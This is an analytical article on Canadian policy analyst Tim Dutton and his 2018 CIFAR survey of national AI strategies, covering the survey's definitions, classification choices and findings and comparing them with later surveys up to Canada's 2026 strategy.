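# Tim Dutton: Canadian AI policy analyst and surveyor of national AI strategies

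## Tim Dutton's career and the first national AI strategies

Tim Dutton is a Canadian policy analyst who in 2018 published two of the early surveys of national AI strategies, which are government plans for supporting and steering artificial intelligence. The first, "An Overview of National AI Strategies", appeared in Politics + AI, an AI policy publication that Dutton founded and edited on the blogging platform Medium. The second, *Building an AI World*, was a report for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation in Toronto. In it, Dutton (2018) counted eighteen strategies and sorted them by type.

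The rest of Dutton's public record consists only of bylines, a title page and a couple of notices from people who recommended the first survey. These show what he wrote and with whom, but not how he came to write it.

### What counts as a national AI strategy

By 2018, many governments were spending money on AI without having a strategy as Dutton defined it. He defined a strategy as a coordinated set of government policies with the clear aim of maximising AI's potential benefits, and minimising its potential costs, for the economy and society. Dutton left the United States off his list because its policies lacked this coordination. The federal government funded AI research and tried to remove regulatory barriers, but it had no overarching plan to guide policymakers.

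*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly compilation of data on the field, defines a strategy as a policy document that states the objective of supporting AI's development while maximising its benefits for society. Unlike Dutton's definition, this one requires only a document and does not mention AI's harms. In practice the two definitions differ less than their wording suggests, because both surveys exclude general digital or innovation plans in which AI is one topic among several. Both give Brazil's E-Digital Strategy as an example of such a plan.

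Dutton found that national AI strategies took many forms, including websites, white papers and task force reports. Canada's began as an item in a federal budget.

### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

The Canadian government gave CIFAR the job of running its AI strategy. CIFAR is a not-for-profit institute, founded in 1982, that brings together researchers from different disciplines and countries. AI was one of its earliest subjects. Its first AI programme began in 1983, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department.

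Canada provided the new money largely because it feared losing researchers. According to Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, Canada had funded work on neural networks through years when the subject could ruin an academic career. When the methods began to work, American firms started recruiting the researchers. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old start-up that the University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students. University administrators and Canadian executives lobbied the federal government for help. David McFarlane, then director of policy to the innovation minister, remembered the AI programme as "an easy one to back".

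Regional politics were harder. McFarlane recalled lobbying from different parts of the country. The government settled on three hubs, each with a famous researcher in the top scientific role: Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Mila in Montréal and Richard Sutton at Amii in Edmonton.

Finance minister Bill Morneau promoted the plan on 30 March 2017, at the launch of the Vector Institute. That day's press release, Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the sum as C$125 million, about US$95 million at the exchange rate Dutton later used. It repeatedly mentions middle-class jobs and companies looking for somewhere to invest. The goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from 2018, are much narrower. CIFAR wanted more AI researchers and skilled graduates, connected centres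 of excellence in the three cities, a national research community, and global "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. The page mentions commercial use of the research only later, among the results CIFAR expected over five years.

The money went to four programmes. One supported the three institutes. Another, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, gives researchers long-term funding to attract them to Canada or keep them there, and also pays for graduate students. CIFAR calls it the cornerstone of the strategy. Only the institutes can nominate researchers for a chair, and a candidate's work has to fit the nominating institute's priorities. A third programme, AI & Society, funded working groups to study how AI would affect the economy, government and society, and to publish their findings for policymakers and the public. The fourth paid for national activities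 such as summer and winter schools and a yearly meeting of the chairs.

Of the three institutes, only Vector was new, having begun in 2017. Bengio founded Mila in 1993, and Amii dates back to 2002. The strategy gave these two federal money and a national role. Dutton and CIFAR both described all three institutes as new, and *Looking ahead*, a CIFAR article (Brooks, 2025), still describes all three as launching as part of the strategy.

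The AI strategy added greatly to CIFAR's budget. In an evaluation of its funding to CIFAR, ISED put the organisation's core budget at about C$21 million a year, and the AI strategy, which it paid for under a separate agreement, at about C$16 million a year. CIFAR was therefore running a national AI strategy when it published a survey of such strategies in 2018.

The design deliberately favoured research over industry. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) gives the purpose of the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, as strengthening Canada's talent base and its competitiveness in AI research. The short profile of Canada in *L'ère de l'IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2020), the French edition of the CIFAR report, shows the same emphasis. It has entries for research, talent, industry and ethics, but the industry entry is essentially a promise that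 the research centres will work with companies. The spaces for the future of work, data, AI in government and inclusion are blank.

Some Canadian executives thought this was a mistake. Louis Têtu, who ran the software company Coveo, complained to Hemmadi that too much of the benefit was going to foreign firms. He pointed to Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor whom Facebook had put in charge of its new Montréal laboratory in September 2017. Garth Gibson, Vector's chief executive, replied that the problem was Canadian companies, which had not known what to do with the technology when it was close at hand. McFarlane defended the approach by saying that AI was still largely an academic subject in 2017, and that other federal programmes later financed companies that used it.

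By January 2022 the strategy had helped universities pay for 109 chairs, and the three institutes had trained more than 1,200 students in 2019 alone, according to a consultancy hired by CIFAR. These figures show that the money funded what it was meant to fund, but they do not measure where the value ended up afterwards, which was Têtu's complaint. The government later moved some way towards the critics with a second phase that added money for commercialisation and standards, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, and with a newer national strategy, AI for All.

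CIFAR has long presented Canada's AI strategy as the world's first national one, and the AI Index, which has no stake in the matter, agrees. But Dutton and colleagues' list of strategies dates Japan's Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy to March 2017, the same month as Canada's. Japan's strategy had no funding attached when it came out, so the safest claim is the narrower one Dutton also made, that Canada's was the first fully funded national AI strategy.

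### Politics + AI and the 2018 survey

Other governments followed quickly. Dutton wrote in the CIFAR report that this was the first time governments around the world had released national plans for the same technology almost simultaneously. He began tracking these plans in his own publication.

Last Week in AI, a news digest, listed "An Overview of National AI Strategies" under the heading "The Latest on AI Policy", with Dutton's name and Medium as the source. The entry opens with the race between countries to lead in AI and a remark by Vladimir Putin. This was a common way to talk about the subject in 2018, but Dutton kept some distance from it in the CIFAR report, which puts "global AI race" in quotation marks.

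The other notice came from New Zealand. A writer for the AI Forum, a membership body there, called Dutton a "Canadian AI Policy expert" and the survey an "excellent resource". The writer added that the survey featured the Forum's own report, so the praise was not quite disinterested. New Zealand had no national AI strategy at the time, and the Forum's report called for the government to start work on one. The CIFAR report still lists New Zealand among the countries developing a strategy. The Medium survey must therefore have included at least one country where people were still arguing for a strategy.

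The two notices, an entry in a list of links and a one-sentence recommendation, show that Dutton's survey had readers outside Canada among people whose job was to follow AI policy. They are modest evidence of influence, and neither discusses how he chose or compared the countries.

### The CIFAR report and its contributing authors

CIFAR published *Building an AI World* on 6 December 2018. The web version credits only Dutton, but the title page of the French edition lists him as lead author and Brent Barron and Gaga Boskovic as contributing authors. It does not specify who wrote which parts. It also gives no job title for Dutton, so it is unclear whether he was a CIFAR employee, a contractor or an outside author.

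Barron's position is much better documented. He worked on research policy and IT strategy for the Ontario government before joining CIFAR, according to *Brent Barron*, a speaker biography from the Hungarian festival MCC Feszt. At CIFAR he worked in government relations and public policy, and he played a key role in designing the 2017 strategy, according to CIFAR's *Brent Barron*. By mid-2018 he was its Director of Public Policy, and he is now chief of staff of its AI team.

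Boskovic was a Public Policy Associate at CIFAR in 2018. In mid-2026, CIFAR's *Staff Directory* listed her as Manager, Government Relations, and did not list Dutton.

Barron had therefore helped to design one of the eighteen strategies and then helped to write the report describing them, for the organisation in charge of carrying that strategy out. This would be a serious problem in a ranking, but it matters less here because Dutton set out only to describe the strategies' priorities and expressly declined to compare or evaluate them. A reader might still want a second source for claims that favour Canada, such as the claim that it was first. The arrangement also had an advantage, because Barron knew from experience how a government puts such a plan together, as few people did in 2018.

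The two contributing authors had other AI projects under way that year, which should not be credited to Dutton. The best documented is a series of workshops in which CIFAR and the Brookfield Institute, a Toronto think tank, had emerging policy leaders work through imagined AI scenarios set in 2028. *AI Futures Policy Lab* (Villeneuve, 2023), an account of the pilot session in June 2018, lists Barron and Boskovic among the contributors but does not name Dutton.

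He also has no byline on the report's second edition, *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), which CIFAR published on 30 May 2020.

### Later roles

Dutton's career after the report is uncertain. The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, profiles a Tim Dutton who was Director of Policy in the Office of the Premier of Ontario and then became Director of Corporate Affairs at Intellijoint Surgical, a medical technology company in Kitchener, Ontario. He may be the same person, but the profile does not mention CIFAR or AI, and no public source found so far connects the two careers.

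## How the CIFAR report counted and classified AI strategies

To write *Building an AI World*, Dutton and his colleagues had to decide what counted as an AI strategy, list the plans that met that definition, sort each plan's measures by subject, judge which subjects mattered most in each plan, and group similar plans. Each step involved choices that affected the results, and the report explains only some of those choices.

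### Which plans made the list

Russia and the United States did not meet the "coordinated" requirement in Dutton's definition, although Dutton and colleagues called both key actors that paid for much AI research through their militaries. They left out Nigeria's new agency for robotics and AI research because it was a single initiative, and the Czech Republic's innovation strategy because AI was only a part of it. The list therefore shows which governments had a plan for AI, but not which were doing the most about it.

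The CIFAR report did not apply the definition strictly. The July version of Dutton's Medium survey, *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (2018), named seventeen governments or regions with a strategy. The CIFAR list, which describes the situation in November, drops the Nordic-Baltic region and adds Australia and Germany. Both additions are based on documents that the survey had covered but not counted as strategies. Australia's is an A$29.9 million item in the May 2018 budget, and Dutton had written in the survey that Australia "does not yet have an artificial intelligence strategy". Germany's is a cabinet paper setting out the goals of a future strategy. The total reached eighteen partly because Dutton had become less strict about what counted as a strategy.

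Denmark is another doubtful case. The CIFAR report excludes Brazil's digital strategy for being too broad, but Dutton noted in the survey that the Strategy for Denmark's Digital Growth covers big data and internet-connected devices as well as AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists Denmark, Japan and South Korea among the countries that address AI within broader plans.

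Mexico's entry is a white paper commissioned by the British Embassy. Two outside organisations, Oxford Insights and C Minds, developed it with the Mexican government. Dutton treated it as official policy because the government had made an announcement about it, though he did not know whether the next president would carry it out.

A stricter count could exclude Australia, Denmark, Germany and Mexico, leaving fourteen. The CIFAR report also acknowledged that it might have missed a strategy, since governments published them in so many forms.

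### Funded strategies and guiding documents

The report next divides the eighteen strategies into two groups. Nine were funded strategies, which governments first announced with specific policies and money. The other nine were guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy and had no money when first announced. The report then divides the funded strategies into three types by content.

| Type | Strategies |
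|---|---|
| Research and talent (funded) | Canada, South Korea |
| Industrialisation (funded) | Australia, Denmark, Singapore, Taiwan |
| Comprehensive (funded) | European Union, France, United Kingdom |
| Guiding document (unfunded) | China, Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |

A country could have both kinds of document. The British government commissioned a review of the AI industry from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive. Their report, published in October 2017, made eighteen recommendations. Six months later, many of them went into the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry. Dutton counted the Sector Deal as Britain's strategy and put it in the funded group. Canada's strategy was easier to classify because it had funding from the start.

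The sums in the funded group range from about US$22 million for Australia to US$1.95 billion for South Korea, but they do not all measure the same thing. France and the European Union both appear at €1.5 billion, but France's figure is a five-year total, while the EU's is a target for annual investment by the end of 2020. Britain's £950 million combines money from government, universities and industry. When the UK government (2018) announced the deal, it put the newly allocated public funding for AI research at just over £300 million.

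The report's tables list Germany twice, as having a guiding document and as developing a strategy, because its funded strategy was due in December 2018. They also list the EU twice, as having a funded strategy and as developing a plan. The total of eighteen counts each only once. The German entry was out of date when CIFAR published the report on 6 December. The text describes Germany's funded strategy as still to come, but Kung, in the second edition, dates it to November 2018. Including that strategy would have made the split ten funded and eight unfunded.

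The report's introduction states that seventeen governments released "multi-million" or even billion-dollar strategies after Canada, but according to the report's own tables, only eight of the seventeen had any funding at launch. Some of the others received money later. China, for example, announced a US$2 billion AI park after publishing its plan. But the report assesses every strategy as it stood when first announced, in order to treat them all alike, and the introduction's claim is wrong on that basis.

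That decision also means that the label "guiding document" shows how a plan began but little about what happened to it. By November 2018, five of the nine guiding documents were in force and Italy's was partly in force, but the report's map has only one category for guiding documents, labelled as not implemented.

### Sorting the measures into eight policy areas

Dutton and his colleagues then sorted the measures in each strategy into eight areas of public policy. Most of these areas already appear among the seven themes listed in the opening paragraph of the Medium survey. For the CIFAR report, they separated government use of AI from business use, separated inclusion from ethics, and put standards and regulations mostly under ethics. The table gives the eight areas with the main entries for Canada and the United Kingdom.

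| Policy area | What belongs there | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | New centres or programmes, or more public research money | Three centres of excellence | More research spending; a larger Alan Turing Institute |
| AI talent development | Attracting, keeping and training specialists | Research centres and CIFAR chairs | Turing fellowships; funded doctorates and master's degrees |
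| Skills and the future of work | Preparing students and workers generally | None | Science and technology education; a national retraining scheme |
| Industrialisation | Encouraging companies to adopt AI; support for start-ups | Centres will work with industry | Foreign investment; funds for start-ups |
| Ethical AI standards | Bodies that write standards or rules; research on explainable AI | CIFAR's AI & Society programme | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
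| Data and digital infrastructure | Open data, test environments | None | Data trusts; legal certainty on data sharing |
| AI in government | Pilot projects in public services | None | A review of government uses; a fund for public-sector technology |
| Inclusion and social well-being | Inclusive growth; diversity in the AI community | None | Promoting a diverse AI workforce |

Canada's rows for data and skills are empty, but Dutton explained in the Medium survey that Canada had such policies separate from its AI strategy. The authors were less strict with Britain. The only entry in the ethics row of its profile is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, although the UK government wrote in its policy paper on the Sector Deal that it was setting up the centre "in addition to this Sector Deal". Without the centre, Britain's strategy would cover seven areas and still be comprehensive, but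 one fewer strategy would cover all eight.

Canada's ethics entry is also generous. The area is meant for bodies that create standards or regulations and for research on explainable and transparent AI. The OECD describes the purpose of the AI & Society programme as fostering a positive reception of AI in society, which differs from writing rules.

An empty row can also reflect a lack of sources. The South Korean profile has five empty rows, more than any other, and its footnotes cite only two online articles about the strategy. The strategy may have had nothing on ethics or data, but two articles are weak evidence of such gaps in a US$1.95 billion programme.

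None of the eight areas covers defence or the safety of advanced AI. The country profiles include measures on these subjects under other headings. South Korea's defence projects are under industrial policy, and Singapore's call for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is under research. The summary results therefore do not show how many governments had plans for either subject. These omissions do not indicate what Dutton thought about alignment or the risk of human extinction from AI.

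### Judging emphasis

The authors next judged how much emphasis each strategy gave each policy area, based on the area's share of funding and attention. They showed the results in a heat map with a row for each strategy and a column for each policy area, in which darker green meant more emphasis. The shades can be compared only within a row. The authors warned that a light square for one country could represent more money than a dark square for another.

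The 2018 report does not include a scoring rule, so readers cannot tell how funding was weighed against attention, how attention was measured, or whether more than one person did the scoring. The nine guiding documents had no funding to assess, so half of the heat map depends on attention alone. Kung contrasts the second edition's method with giving every policy area a unique ranking. This suggests that the first edition ranked the areas within each strategy from first to last, but the 2018 text does not explain how.

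France's funding shows why a rule was needed. According to the Medium survey, €700 million was for research. Start-ups and other companies would get €100 million in the first year, the public investment bank would provide €70 million a year, and another €400 million would go to industrial projects. Research is the largest single item, but industry gets more if the yearly payments continue for five years and all the business items are added together. Either ranking would be defensible, and a reader cannot tell which method the authors used.

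The judgement is easier to follow for Canada, because so little of its strategy was about industry. But the OECD lists making Canada a leading destination for innovative companies among the strategy's aims, so someone who scored aims instead of measures might have given industry a darker square.

### The four types

The report classified the Canadian and South Korean strategies as focused on research and talent. South Korea planned five research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 specialists. It also paid for industrial projects, but the report did not treat these as its main priority. Strategies in the industrialisation group aimed to build up a cluster of AI companies or help existing businesses use the technology. Britain's strategy was classified as comprehensive, like those of France and the EU, because its measures covered almost every area of AI policy.

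Australia is a borderline case between the first two types. It has entries in the same four areas as Canada: research, talent, industry and ethics. Its budget item paid for research projects and doctoral scholarships, and its industrial measures were a technology roadmap and a standards framework. It could be classed as a small research and talent strategy, but the CIFAR report put it under industrialisation, apparently because its stated purpose was to make Australian businesses more productive. The choice is reasonable, but it gives the stated purpose more weight than the Canadian classification does.

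The fourth type, guiding documents, depends on funding at launch, while the other three depend on content. It therefore includes both Italy's white paper, which deals only with AI in public administration, and China's plan, which covers all eight areas and which Dutton had called the most comprehensive of all in the Medium survey. The authors expected Germany to move to the comprehensive group as soon as its funded strategy came out. The individual profiles, rather than the types, show which governments had broad plans.

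### What the report found

Industrialisation was the top priority in eight strategies and research in seven. The text does not name the other three strategies. Judging by their profiles, they were probably those of Italy and the United Arab Emirates, which focused on government, and India, whose main stated objective was inclusion.

The authors concluded that industrialisation was the most highly prioritised area, with research a close second. This ranking depends on counting how many strategies put each area first. Research was among the top three priorities in sixteen strategies and industrialisation in thirteen, so research is well ahead by that measure.

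Five strategies touched all eight areas, and seven touched four or fewer. Inclusion was the lowest priority and the future of work the second lowest. The French edition's appendix, which profiles every strategy except Sweden's, supports the finding about these two areas. All seventeen profiles have an entry for talent, sixteen for industrialisation, fifteen each for research and ethics, twelve for data, eleven for government, nine for the future of work and six for inclusion. Talent was the only area every profiled government addressed, a point missing from the report's summary.

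The strategies of Britain, China, the EU, Germany and India are the five with entries in all eight areas. The count of seven narrow strategies is less certain. Six profiles have four entries or fewer, so the count is right only if Sweden's strategy was also narrow. The French edition also seems to contain copying mistakes. Japan's entries on ethics and government are almost identical to Italy's, and Singapore's entry on the future of work is identical to Mexico's. Without these three entries, eight profiles would have four areas or fewer, even before adding Sweden, and inclusion would still rank last among the eight areas.

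### Whether nearly every strategy was unique

The report's key finding was that nearly all the strategies were unique, with only Australia and Singapore having similar areas of focus and investment. The authors took these differences as evidence that governments were approaching the same technology in very different ways. The report's conclusion omits the exception and says that no two strategies had the same priorities.

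But eight policy areas allow so many combinations that exact matches would be rare in any case. Eighteen strategies make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. If each area is simply present or absent, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles, and if all are equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs is 153 / 256, or about 0.6. With three levels of emphasis, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 profiles, and the expected number falls to about 0.02. If the report ranked all eight areas from first to last, there are 40,320 possible orders, and the expected number falls to about 0.004.

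This is only an illustration, because real profiles are not equally likely. Governments copy each other, and almost all include research and talent. Still, it shows that a lack of exact matches is weak evidence of how different the strategies were. Two governments could agree on seven areas, differ by one shade on the eighth, and both count as unique.

In the French edition's profiles, five strategies cover every subject, so they form ten matching pairs if only the presence or absence of an entry counts. Australia also matches Canada, and Finland matches Mexico. That makes twelve matching pairs among seventeen profiles, while the expected number under the equal-likelihood assumption is about 0.5. The strategies were therefore much more alike in the subjects they covered than the key finding suggests. Their uniqueness comes from the shades of emphasis, for which there is no published rule.

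Dutton's conclusion could still be right, because strategies with entries in the same area often proposed very different things. In the area of inclusion, Britain's entry is about a diverse AI workforce, while China's includes the use of AI in health care and pensions and the maintenance of social stability. The individual measures are better evidence of variety than the heat map is.

### CIFAR's interest in the results

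The authors had said that they would neither compare nor evaluate the strategies. They did avoid evaluation, calling no strategy good or bad and considering it too early to identify best practices. But they had to compare the strategies to sort them into types, and Dutton described Britain's aims as "far more comprehensive" than those of the research and industrialisation groups.

The disclaimer matters because of CIFAR's role in the Canadian strategy, and a few of the report's choices favoured Canada. The report credited Canada for ethics on weak grounds. It also divided strategies first by whether they had funding at launch, which separated Canada's from Japan's, released the same month. The introduction goes further and calls Canada the first country to release and implement a strategy, without mentioning funding. The main source for Canada's profile was CIFAR's own website.

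However, the report does not make Canada's strategy look broad. Only South Korea's profile has fewer entries, and Canada's four empty rows are easy to see. Canada's is also only one of the eighteen strategies, so favourable treatment of it could hardly have changed the overall results. The missing scoring rule is the more serious weakness, because it affects every row of the heat map and prevents anyone outside CIFAR from repeating the work. CIFAR did not publish a scoring scale until the second edition.

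## How later surveys updated and tested the report

CIFAR published a second edition of *Building an AI World* in May 2020. Johnny Kung led the work, with research by Gaga Boskovic, who had contributed to the 2018 edition, and Charlotte Stix. By the survey's cut-off date at the end of January 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had published a strategy, and another 18 countries were developing one.

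### What the second edition kept and changed

Kung kept the core of Dutton's definition, which required a strategy to be coordinated, to provide an overall framework for the government's AI policies, and to be more than one part of a general digital or innovation plan. The main change was to exclude drafts and interim reports, which moved Australia and Italy to the list of countries still developing a strategy. The new rule also excluded interim documents that outside institutions had drafted with a government. Mexico stayed on the main list, although its white paper arguably fits that description.

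Sixteen of Dutton's eighteen entries therefore remained, and twelve countries joined the list. Russia and the United States were among the twelve because both had published national plans in 2019. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the EU had replaced their earlier documents with new strategies, so two of the doubtful entries from 2018, Denmark and Germany, were no longer in doubt.

Kung also kept the division by funding at launch, but the 2020 map puts strategies that had money for only a few measures in the same group as those that had none. Of the sixteen strategies published since the first edition, eight had some funding, including Malta's, which had €6 million for a few individual measures.

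The eight policy areas stayed the same, and the biggest change was in how emphasis was measured. Kung gave every strategy a "specificity" score from 0 to 5 in each area. A 4 or 5 meant specific measures, perhaps with funding. A 2 or 3 meant broad goals, or a plan to work out measures later. A 1 meant the strategy only recognised that the area mattered, and a 0 meant it didn't mention the area.

Publishing this scale was an improvement on the 2018 heat map, but the scale measures how detailed a policy is rather than how high a priority it is. A precisely described but cheap pilot project can score as high as a billion-dollar research programme. The profiles behind the scores also contain at least one copying mistake, in which the EU's entries for data and digital infrastructure repeat its research entries word for word.

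In Kung's chart, data and digital infrastructure, talent and industrial policy had the most specific measures. AI in government and inclusion had the fewest, with inclusion last, as it had been in 2018. Research fell from a close second in 2018 to fifth. This does not mean governments had lost interest in research, because Dutton and colleagues had counted how often an area was a strategy's top priority, while Kung counted how many strategies described it in detail, and the sample had grown by more than half.

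Kung then used a computer program to group the strategies, representing each as a list of eight scores. The distance between two strategies was the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. The program joined the closest strategies first, then joined the resulting groups, measuring the distance between two groups by their two members furthest apart. This produced three clusters: strategies focused on research, talent and industry; broad strategies with less specific measures; and broad strategies with specific ones.

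Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all fell into the first cluster. In 2018, the strategies of Canada and South Korea had been classed as research and talent strategies, those of Singapore and Taiwan as industrialisation strategies, and Japan's as a guiding document. The new scoring did not reproduce Dutton's distinction between research and industrial strategies.

In the key findings, Kung also dropped the claim that nearly every strategy was unique and instead described a trend towards comprehensive strategies. Kung suggested that one reason for this trend in Europe was that the EU had published a broad plan of its own and urged its members to have similar strategies in place by mid-2019.

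### Larger trackers and later citations

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, an online database, in February 2020. A year later it held more than 620 policies from over 60 countries and the EU, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021). The database counts policies, while Dutton counted national strategies, and a country can have many policies but usually has only one current strategy. Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* drew on the database, government websites and news coverage.

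For the latest count, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for a strategy in each of 205 states, including some outside the United Nations. They found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025 and that another 30 strategies were in progress. Oxford Insights, the consultancy that had worked on Mexico's white paper, also produced a figure for 2021. IT-Online reported that 30% of the 160 countries in the consultancy's index, or about 48, had published a strategy.

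| Date | Published strategies | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 18 | Dutton and colleagues |
| January 2020 | 28 | Kung |
| December 2020 | Canada and more than 30 others | *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* |
| December 2020 | 49 | Faveri and Bhasin |
| 2021 | About 48 | Oxford Insights |
| December 2022 | 68 | Faveri and Bhasin |
| December 2025 | 95 | Faveri and Bhasin |

The number of strategies did grow, but the surveys' figures are not directly comparable. The two counts for December 2020 may differ by up to seventeen strategies. Faveri and Bhasin accept any document that deals strictly with AI and covers a whole country, whatever its title. Unlike Dutton, they do not require it to coordinate policy.

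Few of these later works cite Dutton. Kung presents the second edition as an update of the first. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' immigration preferences, cites the CIFAR report. The Living Library, a website that collects articles, reposted the opening of the Medium survey, including Dutton's line "No two strategies are alike". Faveri and Bhasin cite CIFAR's web page on the Canadian strategy but neither of Dutton's surveys.

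### The Brookings cluster analysis

A study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, seems at first to confirm Dutton's claim. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) compared 34 countries on six attributes: data management, algorithmic management, AI governance, capacity development, target industries and public services. Only three pairs had identical profiles: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The United States rated high on all six attributes, and Canada rated low on all six.

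The ratings came from checklists. For algorithmic management, the researchers noted whether each strategy discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust. A clustering program then found three typical patterns, and each country got the rating of the pattern closest to its own. The high pattern included all four topics, the medium pattern only bias and transparency, and the low pattern none. A "medium" rating therefore reflects a particular combination of topics, which only Estonia, Qatar and Spain came close to.

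Three matching pairs is almost four times the number expected if every profile were equally likely. Six attributes with three levels each allow 3⁶ = 729 profiles, and 34 countries form 34 × 33 / 2 = 561 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 561 / 729, or about 0.8. As in the 2018 report, the scarcity of exact matches is poor evidence that governments disagreed. Denford and colleagues also report that research funding, school education and higher education appeared in all the plans.

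That last finding is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR report, in which Canada's entry for skills and the future of work is blank. The sources disagree more sharply about China. Denford and colleagues rated it low on all four parts of algorithmic management, including ethics and transparency, while both CIFAR editions list ethics measures for it. Kung's profile mentions a planned system for explainability and accountability. Readers of Chinese AI policy can evidently disagree about whether China's plan deals with ethics at all, and such disagreements affect any measure of how similar the strategies are.

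The Brookings study went further than CIFAR's surveys by examining the question Kung had ended with, whether including or leaving out a policy area affects a strategy's results. Denford and colleagues compared their ratings with the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries' AI capacity, and found that countries with little focus on public services did worse on research, development, commercial activity and government strategy. They concluded that governments should lead by adopting AI themselves. A correlation cannot show this, since richer countries may do more of everything. The government strategy score also partly measures whether a country has a good national strategy, so some of the correlation may be circular.

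### Convergence and divergence

Faveri and Bhasin came closer to the opposite of Dutton's conclusion. They excluded strategies that were not public or not in English and included updated versions where a country had them, for a total of 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They developed their codes while reading the documents, then reread everything and marked each code as present or absent. They copied the supporting passage beside each code so that another researcher could check their decisions.

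Nearly all the strategies support research (71 of 74) and the ethical use of AI (68). Most aim to build national capacity (61) or to become a leader in AI (59). There is less agreement on more contested subjects. Human rights are a goal in only 23 strategies, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or concentrate on laws and regulation. Fewer than 35 include human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin call this divergence within convergence, meaning that governments adopt the same general language but make different commitments.

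They also compared national strategies with regional ones. African countries' strategies were the closest to their regional plan, the African Union's, perhaps because governments with little AI expertise used it as a template. EU members agreed with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation but put less weight on diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries' strategies had little in common with their regional strategy beyond broad ethical values.

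The evidence that strategies are similar is stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more similar. Faveri and Bhasin counted codes by year of publication, but the number of strategies ranges from three in 2017 to eighteen in 2019, so a code can become more frequent just because more governments published that year. They acknowledge the problem, but thought percentages would also mislead with so few strategies a year. The early strategies were already much alike, since nearly all the profiles in Dutton's report had entries for research and ethics.

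Whether strategies "differ widely" depends mainly on how finely a researcher codes them. Recording only whether a strategy has a broad feature, such as "supports research", makes governments look alike, while scoring several levels of emphasis in several areas makes almost every strategy look unique. Dutton and colleagues measured levels of emphasis, so their key finding that strategies differ widely was almost guaranteed.

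Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing categories in advance by using topic modelling. A computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and a person then decides what subject each group represents. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early study that grouped twelve national strategies in this way. A team at George Mason University took a similar approach, and its topics include contracts and transport, which are not among Dutton's eight areas.

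### National security in the newer schemes

Several newer schemes include subjects that the 2018 report had no category for, the most important of which is national security. Findings on this subject vary with what each study measured. Galindo and colleagues marked defence or security as a target sector for eight of 21 countries, and cybersecurity for four. Denford and colleagues found no country that planned to use AI in its defence industry, but they distrusted this result because the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022. Faveri and Bhasin found national security among the goals of 15 of their 74 strategies. They suggest that the number is low because governments often deal with military AI in separate defence strategies, as Canada did in 2026.

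Their own codes leave out some of the newest subjects, and they recommend that future studies add codes for access to computing power, national control of data, and AI safety. Canada's latest strategy covers all three.

### Canada's 2026 strategy under Dutton's scheme

Canada began to move away from a strategy limited to research and talent in 2021, with the second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. ISED still gave CIFAR C$208 million of that phase's initial C$443.8 million for talent and research. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The table sorts the main measures in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) into Dutton's eight areas. The sorting and the resulting classification are this report's own application of the 2018 scheme, not CIFAR's.

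| Policy area | Main measures in AI for All |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | A public supercomputer; research on safe AI models |
| AI talent development | CIFAR chairs to rise from 130 to nearly 200; faster entry for skilled workers |
| Skills and the future of work | Free AI training; up to 90,000 AI-related job opportunities |
| Industrialisation | C$500 million for regional adoption programmes; a C$500 million growth fund |
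| Ethical AI standards | Certification of trustworthy AI products; new privacy and online safety laws |
| Data and digital infrastructure | C$700 million for small firms' computing; C$200 million for health data |
| AI in government | Faster purchasing of AI systems; technical fellows in government |
| Inclusion and social well-being | Support for Indigenous-led projects; a standard for accessible AI |

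Canada had entries in four areas in 2017 and now has them in all eight. It also announced money and specific policies together, so AI for All is a funded strategy. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* notes that some of the measures had been announced before, but Dutton's test does not require all the money to be new. Canada would therefore move from the research and talent group to the comprehensive one, alongside Britain, France and the EU.

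It could arguably be called an industrialisation strategy instead. The government mainly wants people and businesses to use AI, and aims to raise the share of businesses doing so from 12% to 60% by 2034. The apparently new commitments with stated amounts total about C$2.4 billion, or C$2.2 billion if the health data projects are part of a separate C$200 million health programme. About half goes to regional adoption, the growth fund and commercialisation. The share rises to more than three quarters with the computing fund, which is also for businesses. Canada could fall into the industrialisation group if classed by its stated purpose, as the CIFAR report apparently did with Australia. Britain is the closer precedent, however, because the report called its Sector Deal comprehensive even though it was an agreement with industry.

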